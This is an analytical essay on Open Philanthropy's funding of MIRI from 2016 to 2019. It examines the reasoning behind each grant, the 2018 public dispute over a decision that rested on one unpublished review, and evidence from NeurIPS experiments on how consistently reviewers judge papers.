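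That record deserves some weight, but it is better evidence that MIRI can recognize a problem than that it can choose the mathematics to solve it. MIRI shared the foundation's values, which made it more likely to use the money for the purpose the foundation cared about, but that is no evidence about the mathematics. The technical advisers were also thoughtful and well informed, and they were mostly doubtful. Dewey deferred to them as well, so his respect for MIRI's staff could keep his estimate from falling very low without making it high.

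### How much HRAD to pay for

Dewey expected most of the value of the foundation's current grants for technical safety research to come from field-building, which meant increasing the number of people who understood both AI research and the risks of advanced AI in depth. HRAD did much less for this than other safety research because it had attracted so few AI researchers. That made him significantly more enthusiastic about funding the other work.

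Two practical points, both already made in the 2016 writeup, favored HRAD. Other funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could expand as soon as it had more money, whereas most other technical safety grants also took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

Dewey concluded that the foundation should support some HRAD. He wanted enough work done to keep producing evidence about whether HRAD could apply to advanced AI, to let other researchers come across it and perhaps become advocates, and to give a reasonable chance of finding out if it was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and as far as he knew its staff did not consider it too small to make steady progress. He was therefore ambivalent about using Good Ventures' money to increase MIRI's capacity for HRAD.

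This is an argument for funding HRAD to learn whether it helps. A large program would probably waste money if HRAD had only a 10% chance of helping, but with no program at all, nobody would learn whether the doubts were justified. The argument's weakness is that it only works if the funder knows what evidence would change its mind. Dewey was clear that he would be most likely to raise his estimate if someone used an HRAD-style description to explain or fix a problem in a current AI system. But he did not know how many strong advocates among AI researchers it would take to persuade him, and said much would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

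Some readers thought Dewey was too cautious. One suspected that he would have called MIRI about the right size even if it had been half or twice as big. The same reader argued that if HRAD had a 10% chance of being decisive, every available researcher should work on it. Another pointed out that Good Ventures had a lot of money and that good opportunities in AI safety were scarce.

These objections have some force at a foundation willing to back projects with a 90% chance of failure. But Dewey's 10% was the chance that HRAD would help if it matured, not the chance that a larger MIRI would bring it to maturity in time. Suppose that doubling MIRI's staff made HRAD five percentage points more likely to mature before anyone built advanced AI. The extra staff would then add half a percentage point to the chance that HRAD helped (0.05 × 0.10). That could still be worth a few million dollars if the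 alternative was a catastrophe. Dewey didn't estimate what extra researchers would achieve, so his figures aren't enough to determine whether MIRI should have grown.

Soares replied mostly about the technical case, but added that the two organizations were still discussing the points in the post, so Dewey's view of MIRI was not the foundation's final position.

### Hedging across research agendas

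A funder can also support MIRI because its research differs from everyone else's. Krakovna (2017) made this argument in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, a month after Dewey's post. Since nobody knew what advanced AI would be like, Krakovna argued, research teams should start from different assumptions so that at least some were more likely to be right. Safety researchers in industry, for example, tended to assume a closer resemblance between current and future systems than MIRI did. MIRI also focused on a single unified agent, whereas others had considered systems built from many separately trained parts. Krakovna called MIRI's research "somewhat controversial" but thought it quite useful, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

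Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose all of a funder's current projects assume that advanced AI will resemble today's, and at least one of them succeeds in 60 of 100 possible futures. A new project based on the same assumption might succeed in 50 futures, but it adds nothing if those 50 are all among the 60. A project that succeeds in only 10 futures adds all 10 if they are among the other 40. The funder should then prefer the second project, even though it is only one-fifth as likely to succeed.

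Open Philanthropy had made a similar point in 2016 when it praised MIRI for adding to the field's intellectual diversity. The argument fits Dewey's view of HRAD, since much of his hope for it rested on futures where advanced AI looked unlike today's. But Dewey had already allowed for what other alignment research might achieve when he gave his 10% figure. A funder who started from that figure and then gave MIRI extra credit for covering different futures would be counting much of the same advantage twice.

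Hedging is also a better reason to keep MIRI going than to enlarge it, because a second team working from the same assumptions covers no new ones. Krakovna's list of relatively neglected assumptions included AI systems made of separate parts and less popular learning algorithms, and a funder who wanted more variety could have spent additional money on those. Krakovna also suggested that grantmakers might first remove weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. These points gave Open Philanthropy little reason to pay for a bigger MIRI, but three months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy announced a much larger grant in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

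## The October 2017 grant of $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy's second grant to MIRI provided $3.75 million over three years. It came 14 months after the first and was seven and a half times as large. Both grants were for general support, and Nick Beckstead was the grant investigator for both. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* describes the second grant as by far the largest contribution the institute had received.

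Open Philanthropy explained the new grant in fewer than 500 words, compared with several thousand for the earlier one. It still tended to write in detail about large or controversial grants, and this one was arguably both. Beckstead reviewed the public page but did not write it. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that staff usually recommended a grant in an internal document, which colleagues later adapted for publication. Beckstead's own case for the grant may therefore have been fuller than the published one.

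### One favorable review

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for not having recommended more in 2016. It had not been convinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other safety research, it had found the technical quality of the work hard to judge, and it had worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. It then named two changes that answered the last two concerns, but its doubts about the approach remained.

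The change that concerned MIRI's work was a very positive review of logical induction by an anonymous machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of the foundation's close advisers rated this researcher as outstanding, and the machine learning community generally agreed. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody who met these three criteria to a comparable extent and was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

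The criteria make sense in light of the 2016 review. Paul Christiano had been the most optimistic of the technical advisers, but he had worked with MIRI. The outside academics had no such ties, but Open Philanthropy had chosen them for their technical expertise, not for any interest in AI safety. Three months before the new grant, Daniel Dewey had counted the lack of strong support among AI researchers as evidence against HRAD. Until then, MIRI had lacked the support of a leading machine learning researcher who cared about safety and admired logical induction.

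One such person could affect the decision because the foundation's rules for hits-based giving allowed staff to side with particular experts when experts disagreed. Critics soon objected to relying so heavily on a single unpublished review.

Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally offer a comparable grant to any lab on the basis of such a review alone. It called the review a significant update to the original case for MIRI, and from that case it singled out MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, shared values, distinctive perspectives and history of work in the area. All of these reasons appeared in some form in the 2016 writeup, where they helped to justify $500,000, so they cannot by themselves explain why the grant grew.

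The review counted for so much partly because it offered evidence that MIRI could do first-rate technical work, which the earlier case had lacked. To solve a problem with mathematics, a group must both understand the problem and do good mathematics on it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy already had some confidence in MIRI's motives and its grasp of the risks, but little in its technical output.

The technical advisers' opinions had changed much less. Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of their opinions and arguments still left it skeptical of the value of MIRI's research. This skepticism is compatible with a very positive review, because an impressive theorem can still be useless for making AI safer.

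In its new explanation, Open Philanthropy no longer mentioned MIRI's machine learning agenda or the time that MIRI's staff had spent on the review, which had been among its reasons in 2016. It also did not mention the reasons Beckstead had added for individual donors in December 2016, though these may have influenced his recommendation.

Open Philanthropy had worried less about its advisers' doubts in another case that year. According to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), some advisers had reservations about the research plan of Yoshua Bengio, who led one of the top academic deep learning groups. The foundation was not especially concerned, since it expected researchers in a new field to disagree about which directions were promising. It gave the Montreal institute $2.4 million over four years. Regardless of the plan, another reason for the grant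 was that it could introduce some of the most talented machine learning researchers to AI safety, since many of them spent time in Bengio's lab before moving elsewhere. MIRI had no comparable role in training researchers, and its core work was the research that the advisers doubted.

### A nontrivial chance of extreme value

The review gave Open Philanthropy what it considered a "much more robust" case that MIRI's research "has a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable," given how different it is from other work on AI safety. The review did not convince Open Philanthropy that the research would probably succeed.

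A funder can accept that claim and still expect the research to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder can spend $3.75 million on either of two projects. A conventional project has a 50% chance of producing 10 units of benefit, for an expected value of 5 units (0.50 × 10). An unusual project has a 1% chance of producing 1,000 units, for an expected value of 10 units (0.01 × 1,000). The funder should choose the unusual project. An adviser's prediction that it will fail is almost certainly right, but is not a good reason to reject it.

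Open Philanthropy reasoned this way about AI in general. When it explained a grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI in March, it wrote that it would generally invest a lot in this cause for a relatively small chance of very large impact (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

A more robust case can justify a bigger grant, even if the project's actual chance of success is unchanged, because a funder who is unsure of that chance has to average over the possibilities. For example, the funder might think the unusual project's chance of success is either 1% or only 0.001%, and at first give the higher figure a credence of 20%. The average chance is then about 0.2%, and the expected value is about 2 units, less than the conventional project's 5. If a favorable review raises the funder's credence in the higher figure to 60%, the average chance rises to about 0.6% and the expected value to about 6 units. The unusual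 project is then the better choice, even though the funder still considers it more than 99% likely to fail.

The conclusion is also sensitive to small changes in these numbers. The two projects are equally good if the average chance of success is 0.5%, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.6% chance from a 0.4% chance. If a success would be worth 500 units instead of 1,000, the expected value after the review falls from 6 units to 3, and the conventional project is better again. Open Philanthropy published no figures for the chance or the benefit. "Nontrivial" could mean 10% or 0.1%, and a grant that is excellent at 10% may be poor at 0.1%.

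The effect of the review also depends on what it is evidence for. For MIRI's research to be extremely valuable, MIRI has to solve its problems and the solutions have to help people build safe AI. Suppose the chance of the first is 10% and the chance of the second, if the first happens, is 2%, so the overall chance is 0.2%. If a review of logical induction persuades the funder that MIRI is twice as likely to solve its problems, the overall chance doubles to 0.4%. But for someone who thinks the solutions would be useless, the overall chance is close to zero even after doubling. Open Philanthropy presented the review mainly as an answer to its difficulty in judging technical quality, so it is better evidence about MIRI's ability than about the usefulness of its agenda.

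MIRI's research met the condition of being different from other work, which raises the benefit of funding it, since other researchers were less likely to produce the same results anyway. But Open Philanthropy had already given MIRI credit for this in 2016.

Even a sound estimate of the research's value does not determine how much to give. Dewey's 10% credence in HRAD is surely nontrivial, but he was still ambivalent about paying for a larger MIRI.

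Long shots are also especially vulnerable to optimism. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters to an estimate of 50%, but it can make a project with no chance of success appear to have a 0.5% chance. The foundation has since rewritten Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving. In the new version, it acknowledges that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and concludes that uncertainty can be a practical reason to prefer a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one looks better in theory. That advice would have weakened the 2017 case for MIRI.

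### Whether a large grant still looked like an endorsement

The other change Open Philanthropy named was in its own grantmaking. Since its first grant to MIRI, it had recommended several other grants in AI safety, so it was less concerned that a larger grant would signal an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. When a foundation has made only a few grants in a field, people may assume that the recipient of a large one is its favorite.

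In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that it chose $500,000 to signal its attitude toward MIRI. It did not say until 2017 that the small number of other grants was also a reason to keep the amount down. The later reason is plausible, and the foundation's own figures can be used to test it. The table lists its main AI grants from August 2016 to July 2017, followed by the new one to MIRI.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Source |
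|---|---|---:|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Open Philanthropy |
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | Open Philanthropy |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | May 2017 | $2,400,000 | Good Ventures |
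| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | Good Ventures |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Five smaller grants, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Yale University, the Future of Life Institute, AI Impacts and Stanford, added about $860,000, according to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. They bring the total to about $47.9 million.

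According to the article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given around $7.5 million to reduce AI risk by September 2016. MIRI's $500,000 was about 7% of that. By July 2017, other grants had reduced MIRI's share to about 1%. The October grant raised MIRI's total to $4.25 million and its share to about 9%, only slightly above the 2016 figure. The comparison is rough because the $7.5 million includes some money from before August 2016.

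In 2016, Open Philanthropy had considered a larger grant to MIRI, of about $3 million over two years. If it had made that grant instead of the $500,000 one, MIRI would have received about 30% of all the money for AI risk up to then ($3 million out of $10 million). Open Philanthropy was right that a large grant would have stood out much more in 2016 than in 2017.

Most of the difference comes from the grant to OpenAI. Without it, MIRI's share after October 2017 would be about 24%. Open Philanthropy expected most of that grant's benefit to come from a partnership with a leading laboratory, in which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, rather than from the work the money would pay for. The grant is therefore weak evidence of which safety research the foundation preferred.

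A comparison with academic groups is less favorable to the argument. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had said that $500,000 a year was similar to what it expected to give the better academic groups. The new grant gave MIRI $1.25 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, $600,000 for the Montreal institute and about $334,000 for Liang's group at Stanford. By the 2016 standard, the new grant would suggest that Open Philanthropy now thought more highly of MIRI than of any of these groups.

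Some of the other grants were also older than their dates suggest. Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) dates the Berkeley award to August 29, 2016, the same month as MIRI's first grant. Open Philanthropy counted the Oxford and Montreal grants among its 2016 recommendations, but its records show them under 2017 because it lists grants only when they are complete. The foundation could therefore see within a few months that MIRI would be one AI grantee among several. Its concern about endorsement was a reason to wait, but that concern was bound to weaken as the program grew. The end of that concern made a large grant easier to give but was not itself a reason to fund MIRI.

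### Why $1.25 million a year

This time Open Philanthropy based the amount on MIRI's budget, aiming to cover about half of it, rather than choosing the amount as a signal. MIRI had given the foundation a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The grant provided $1.25 million a year, which was 50% of that estimate, so the estimate must have been about $2.5 million. The increase was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. MIRI expected to spend the money mostly on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff.

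A budget of $2.5 million would allow MIRI to grow only moderately, since it was already spending about $2 million a year in 2016. Nate Soares had told Open Philanthropy that year that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. The foundation was open to giving more than $1.25 million a year if MIRI could usefully spend more than its conservative estimate, as long as the foundation judged the extra spending valuable enough and other donors kept paying at least half.

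The grant came to $1.25 million a year, $250,000 less than the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. But it lasted three years instead of two, so the total was $750,000 more. The two annual amounts were also similar as shares of MIRI's income. MIRI had expected $1.6–2 million from other sources in 2016, so $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy would have been 43 to 48% of its income, compared with 20 to 24% for the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy gave. In 2017 Open Philanthropy therefore accepted roughly the level of support it had turned down a year earlier, when MIRI had planned to grow more.

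Open Philanthropy also usually limited its support to about half of an organization's funding. Muehlhauser (2017) explained in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* that depending too heavily on one source makes an organization's funding fragile. If Open Philanthropy supplied 90% of a charity's income and then lost interest, the charity would probably have to close. MIRI understood the policy as a way to help funders coordinate and to protect the independence of the organizations they support.

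Coordination is difficult because two donors who both want a charity to succeed may each hope that the other will pay. A donor who learns that the other is ready to fill the whole gap has a reason to give nothing. Soares had suspected something similar during MIRI's 2016 fundraiser. A limit of half should reassure such donors that their money is still needed.

However, Muehlhauser worried about the incentives donors would face if Open Philanthropy applied the limit by matching whatever all the other donors gave. Some might hold back so that the charity's funding gap looked larger, and others might give early so that Open Philanthropy had more to match. He listed these as open questions, and the foundation had not settled them when it made the MIRI grant.

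Open Philanthropy sometimes exceeded this limit. It supplied about 75% of the budget of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and its grant to the Alliance for Safety and Justice, a criminal justice group, made up 54% of that group's income in 2016. So it could have paid for more than half of MIRI's work if it had been enthusiastic enough. It chose to fund half, which was about as much as its normal policy allowed, and relied on other donors to share the risk.

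### The conditions set in 2016

MIRI did not have to meet Open Philanthropy's conditions in 2017, because they were meant for the deeper reassessment planned after two years. But Open Philanthropy increased its funding before that reassessment, and a three-year grant made in October 2017 would last until 2020, well beyond the reassessment's planned date. It is therefore reasonable to ask how many of the conditions MIRI had met.

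One condition was a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of the research reviewed in 2016. The new review made the technical quality of MIRI's work easier to judge, at least for the foundation's staff. It helped much less in judging relevance, and Open Philanthropy remained skeptical of that despite the advisers' arguments. MIRI had not met this condition on a strict reading, but it had partly met a looser version because the case that the research might be extremely valuable had become stronger.

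Open Philanthropy did not claim either of the other two possibilities, which were impressive results from the machine learning agenda and new positive impact of some other kind. Its published reasons do not clearly establish any of the three.

MIRI did better when judged by two other statements in the 2016 writeup. Open Philanthropy had said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable, and it now said it had one. It had also said it would probably increase its support if a strong argument emerged for both the relevance and the technical impressiveness of MIRI's research. The review provided the argument for technical impressiveness, but Open Philanthropy increased its support without a comparable argument for relevance.

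Open Philanthropy set no public conditions for the next renewal. It had been more specific with the Montreal institute three months earlier, when it planned to talk with Bengio after six months and then every year, and said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research it did not find particularly promising. A similar condition would have been hard to apply to MIRI, since Open Philanthropy already doubted most of the MIRI research it had reviewed.

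### The staff's suggestions in December 2017

Two months after the grant, Open Philanthropy published its staff's new suggestions for individual donors. The suggestions covered organizations whose funding gaps Open Philanthropy had not completely filled. MIRI still qualified because half of its budget had to come from other sources.

Dewey included MIRI among five suggestions for reducing AI risk but offered no new argument for it. He referred readers to what he and Beckstead had written the year before and to the October writeup. He wrote more about the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had a paper accepted for oral presentation at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream researchers had received better. Many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral program in AI were mentioning safety as a possible research topic. This was evidence of the field-building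 that he had expected to produce most of the value of the foundation's technical safety grants.

Beckstead began by advising donors who already knew where to give, and did not expect more thought to change their minds, to give there. Others could let a better-informed person decide, and those who trusted him to do so could give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which he managed. Donors who did not know whom to trust could enter a donor lottery and think carefully only if they won.

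His next choice, which he thought was close behind, was either the Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI, and he had no strong preference between them. A year earlier he had put MIRI first because it seemed to need money more, but he now saw less difference in how much more funding each could use. The October grant was probably part of the reason, although he did not say so.

Beckstead had nevertheless become more favorable to both. He now tentatively preferred groups working directly on AI safety to groups promoting effective altruism, partly because he was more impressed than before by the track records of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, including their ability to attract talented people. Some of his friends had reached similar conclusions, though he did not know if their reasons were the same. Attracting talented people might have counted as the new positive impact that Open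 Philanthropy had asked for in 2016, but the foundation had not used it to justify the October grant. Beckstead did not mention logical induction or its anonymous reviewer.

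## The 2018 dispute over a decision resting on one unpublished review

In 2018 a philosopher of science who wrote as Dunja criticized the $3.75 million grant on a forum for effective altruists. Her research was on how to tell which scientific projects are worth pursuing. She accepted for the sake of argument that AI safety deserved funding, but she objected to how Open Philanthropy had chosen MIRI. The foundation had explained a $500,000 grant at length, and she expected at least as much explanation for one more than seven times larger. Instead, the explanation was very short and relied on one anonymous expert's praise for logical induction, a result that had not appeared in a journal.

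Before posting, she had written to both organizations. MIRI did not reply. Open Philanthropy eventually told her that it had based its assessment largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's identity.

Dunja objected that outsiders could not read the review. She had no objection to the reviewer's anonymity, which is normal in academic publishing, and suggested that Open Philanthropy could have published the review without the identifying details. Publishing it would have required the reviewer's consent. A funder can ask for consent before it commissions a review, but some experts would then decline and others would write less frankly.

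Dunja wanted Open Philanthropy to choose research more as public science agencies do. It would announce an open call setting out the questions it wanted answered, ask a panel of experts to assess the proposals and the applicants' competence, and extend the funding only if the work went well. It could also divide the money between two groups. She compared the MIRI grant with the European Research Council's starting grants, which usually support a team of five for five years with about €1.5 million. That is about €300,000 a year, against $1.25 million a year for MIRI. The comparison is a little unfair, because a starting grant pays for one team's project and Open Philanthropy was paying half the costs of an institute. But the council's applicants have to persuade a panel, and Dunja saw no reason why a larger grant should need less scrutiny.

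### The defense and her answers

The longest defense came from a commenter called Benito, who began with hits-based giving. Karnofsky had written that the ideal philanthropic hit would support an important idea whose potential most people did not see. Outsiders would therefore often think Open Philanthropy overconfident and underinformed, and Karnofsky admitted there was a real risk that they were right. A funder that makes only the grants it can defend to everyone passes up the risky ones this strategy is meant to support. Benito thought the foundation had probably known that the MIRI grant would look like a mistake to some people and made it anyway.

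Benito also thought the short explanation was less thin than it looked, because most of the case for MIRI was already in the 2016 writeup and the new one only had to add what had changed. He added that the yearly amount had grown two and a half times, not seven. His correction about the size of the increase is fair, but his defense of the explanation is weaker, because Open Philanthropy had also argued in the 2016 writeup for keeping the grant small.

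Benito first defended leaving grant decisions to individuals, then recognized that Dunja was asking for a panel to assess the research. He expected that Open Philanthropy would have wanted one for a fairly mainstream topic, but researchers on AI alignment did not yet agree on methods or even on a precise statement of the questions. Machine learning researchers, the obvious panelists, were better at judging whether machine learning research would be useful soon than questions about far more advanced systems. An open call might also backfire, because existing teams could describe their current work in the funder's terms without changing what they did.

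Another argument against panels is that majority voting works against projects that a few experts admire and most do not, which are the projects a hits-based funder is looking for. Suppose a conventional proposal impresses 60% of qualified experts and an unusual one impresses 20%. If one expert chosen at random decides, the conventional proposal is three times as likely to be funded. If a majority of three independent experts decides, the chances become about 65% and 10%, so the conventional proposal is more than six times as likely to be funded.

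A funder can listen to three experts without letting them vote, however. When another commenter suggested asking one trusted and very knowledgeable researcher, Dunja asked why not two or three, in case one was biased or missed something important. Open Philanthropy had in fact heard from its skeptical advisers as well, but it did not publish what any of them thought of logical induction. It could have collected several opinions on the paper, summarized them and still sided with the enthusiast. (From 2019 a committee set the size of its grants to MIRI, which changed who decided the amount and not who reviewed the research.)

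Dunja's main answer to Benito was that he had described how Open Philanthropy worked without showing that it worked well, since an ineffective charity could publish the same principles. She also denied that a field without settled methods has no standards. Her example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. He was far too confident that he was right, and the evidence at the time left serious problems, but experts could still have seen that the theory was worth pursuing. She thought people who found no standards for judging new ideas had usually confused whether a theory is promising with whether it is probably true. If nobody could specify what progress on alignment would look like, she did not see how Open Philanthropy could know that MIRI was making any, or that other researchers would not do better.

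The defense also fits poorly with the grant in one respect, because if machine learning researchers are the wrong people to judge MIRI, praise from one of them should not count for much either. Open Philanthropy could reply that it had looked for someone both eminent in machine learning and interested in AI safety, and that few people were. That is reasonable, but it supports looking for two or three such people rather than stopping at one.

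Open calls were possible in AI safety. Open Philanthropy later used one to choose doctoral students for an AI fellowship. The 2021 class had four members, chosen from 397 applicants, and cost about $1 million over five years. But students are easier to compare than institutes, and in 2017 hardly any other institute was doing what MIRI did.

The argument about publications went partly against Dunja. She had written that MIRI had published no journal article since 2015 and nothing in prestigious conference proceedings, then corrected the post to mention five conference papers from 2016, some of which looked to her like technical reports. Gregory Lewis, who had become a donor to MIRI by losing his bet, replied that computer scientists value conference papers more than journal articles. He pointed to the short version of logical induction and to two papers at a respected conference on uncertainty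 in AI, although one of those two had no author affiliated with MIRI. By his rough comparison, MIRI seemed about as productive as Norwegian computer scientists, who each produced about half a paper to one paper a year. Dunja had not known about the short version and agreed that peer-reviewed proceedings count, but she still thought a few papers in two or three years was a poor record for a group with this much money. An average record doesn't support the charge that MIRI was unproductive, but it gives no reason to single MIRI out for a large grant.

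Other commenters treated secrecy and method as separate complaints. One thought Open Philanthropy should keep its approach and reject panels, but agreed that it had explained this grant badly. This commenter also argued that effective altruists could hold a foundation from their own movement to a higher standard than the public would. Another suggested that having to defend a decision in writing probably improves it, even if the funder ignores the public's response. A third replied that formal procedures take time and staff, and that nobody had shown they would have produced better grants in this field.

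Near the end, Benito summarized Dunja's position, and she accepted the summary. She was asking why so many people treated Open Philanthropy's strategy as good when they lacked the information to tell, not claiming to know that it was bad. Benito trusted the foundation because of its hiring, its choice of causes and the quality of its staff's published research, but he conceded that a grant from it was often not enough to persuade him to donate to the recipient. Dunja was right on this narrower question. No outsider could check the most important new evidence for the grant, so a reader who approved of the grant was mostly trusting the people who made it.

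### How far reviewers agree

Whether one reviewer is enough depends partly on how often another would have reached the same verdict. Cortes and Lawrence tested this in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference then called NIPS, and revisited the test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). For the test, they randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers into two committees, and had both committees judge each chosen paper independently.

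The two committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%, and agreed mostly on which papers to reject. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. This was still better than chance, since committees that picked papers at random would have shared a little under a quarter of their choices.

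A larger experiment seven years later gave almost the same result. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2023), two committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and rerunning the reviews would again have changed about half of the accepted list. The analysis also suggested that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. This is a problem for a funder seeking rare, enormous successes, because it has to be very selective.

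Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' personal opinions. After they corrected for some reviewers marking more generously than others, about half of the variation in scores (1.28) reflected a judgment that reviewers shared, and the other half (1.27) was particular to each reviewer. If personal opinions are independent, averaging three reviewers' scores divides the personal part by three, which raises the shared part from about 50% of the total to about 75% (1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/3)). So Dunja had good reason to want two or three reviewers. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the average scores of the two real committees had a correlation of only 0.55, while this calculation implies about 0.75.

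More reviewers make a verdict more consistent, but it can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. They also argued that if committees make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no one kind of paper is rejected every time. This gives Benito's side some support, since a field whose funders trust different experts is less likely to neglect the same good idea everywhere. The 2014 conference accepted any paper in the experiment that either committee wanted to accept.

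Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later to see whether the scores had predicted anything. They found no correlation between scores and citations among the accepted papers. Among the rejected papers, many of which had since appeared elsewhere, better scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's value, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. But if the conclusion is right, a very favorable review is good evidence that a paper is not poor, but much weaker evidence that it will prove important.

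These results apply only partly to grants. A conference has a limited number of places, so many of its disagreements are about borderline papers, where either decision is defensible. Open Philanthropy had no such quota. Conference reviewers also judge finished work, while a funder has to predict what a group will do next, which is presumably harder. The review of logical induction was closer to a conference review, because it assessed a finished paper. But giving MIRI three more years of general support based on that paper required a prediction, and the NeurIPS experiments did not test how well experts make such predictions.

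### How much one review should move a skeptic

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that MIRI's mathematics is exceptionally good, leaving aside whether it would make AI safer. Suppose also that a leading expert would write a very favorable review 60% of the time if the work is exceptional, and 15% of the time if it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the work would be exceptional in 100, and 60 of those would get a very favorable review. So would 135 of the other 900. The work is therefore exceptional in 60 of the 195 cases with such a review, and the skeptic's estimate should rise from 10% to about 31%. That is a large change, but the skeptic should still think the work is probably not exceptional.

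An enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder kept asking people until it got one, because with enough attempts it would probably get one even for mediocre work. The table gives the skeptic's new credence for different numbers of independent experts the funder was prepared to ask, assuming it reported only that one of them was enthusiastic.

| Experts the funder would ask | Chance of finding an enthusiast if the work is exceptional | Chance if it is not | Skeptic's new credence |
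|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| 3 | 94% | 39% | 21% |
| 5 | 99% | 56% | 17% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 80% | 12% |

After ten attempts, the good review is almost no evidence. The case is weaker if the skeptic learns that the other experts read the same work and were unimpressed. With one unenthusiastic review alongside the favorable one, the skeptic's credence is about 17%. With two it falls to 9%, below where it started, and with four to 2%.

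Open Philanthropy said it had found no comparable enthusiast before. This suggests there had been earlier disappointments, but it does not show how many suitable people had read "Logical Induction", and the number may have been small. The outside academics who gave lukewarm verdicts in 2016 had reviewed other papers, so their verdicts are not direct evidence against this one. Open Philanthropy could have published the number of experts it had asked and a count of their verdicts without identifying anyone, which would have given readers a much better idea of how much weight to give the review.

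The foundation's staff were in a better position than its readers because they had the reviewer's reasoning. The soundness of an argument does not depend on how many people a funder consulted, so staff who could follow the reasoning were entitled to change their minds by more than the table allows. But they had needed an outside expert because they found the technical quality of MIRI's work hard to judge, so they must also have relied to some extent on the reviewer's authority.

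### The advisers' background

The calculation assumes that experts form their opinions independently. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in online discussions of AI safety, had given a reason to doubt this in 2017, when he commented on Dewey's post that the technical advisers shared a leaning toward machine learning. If the four also shared a blind spot, their doubtful opinions might be little more informative than one.

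A commenter, speaking personally and not for Open Philanthropy, replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and moved toward machine learning over time. Given that history, Christiano's views are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with MIRI's work. Dai answered by naming eight other people who wrote on a forum about agent foundations, three of whom had joined MIRI only after the 2016 grant.

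The three would have brought their own bias. One of them, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, co-authored the logical induction paper. People who know an unusual research program well often studied it because they already found it promising, so a funder that consulted only them would hear too much enthusiasm, and one that consulted only their rivals might hear too little. Open Philanthropy could have consulted people from both groups.

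Dai's objection also makes the later review stronger evidence, because a machine learning researcher wrote it. Suppose a researcher with this background would praise exceptional work of MIRI's kind only 40% of the time, and lesser work only 5% of the time. A favorable review would then raise the skeptic's credence from 10% to 47%, instead of 31%.

The rest of Dai's complaint concerned OpenAI, and the favorable review does not address it. Two of the four advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI, a much larger grantee than MIRI. The foundation had consulted people about the MIRI grant who might prefer a different approach from MIRI's, but as far as Dai could tell, it had not consulted anyone similarly inclined to criticize OpenAI, such as a researcher on highly reliable agent design. The commenter who had defended the choice of Christiano was critical of deep learning, OpenAI's favored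 method, but still thought the OpenAI grant was a pretty good idea. The commenter noted that Open Philanthropy regularly consulted MIRI's staff, but did not know whether it had done so about OpenAI. The commenter also doubted that adding agent foundations researchers as advisers was the right remedy, but agreed that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on the foundation and that people were right to demand better.

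## The committee and the grants of 2019 and 2020

Nick Beckstead was the grant investigator for Open Philanthropy's first two grants to MIRI. A committee took over that role for the 2019 and 2020 grants, and the foundation published only a few sentences explaining them. Critics had complained in 2018 that the foundation relied on too few people and explained too little. The committee partly addressed the first complaint by giving more people a say in the amount, but the foundation now explained its reasons even less than before.

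### How the committee worked

The committee set grants for several of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Its members were staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organizations. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, they read materials that the organizations submitted, then met to discuss them and how much more money each organization could use. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees and could save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations to set the grants.

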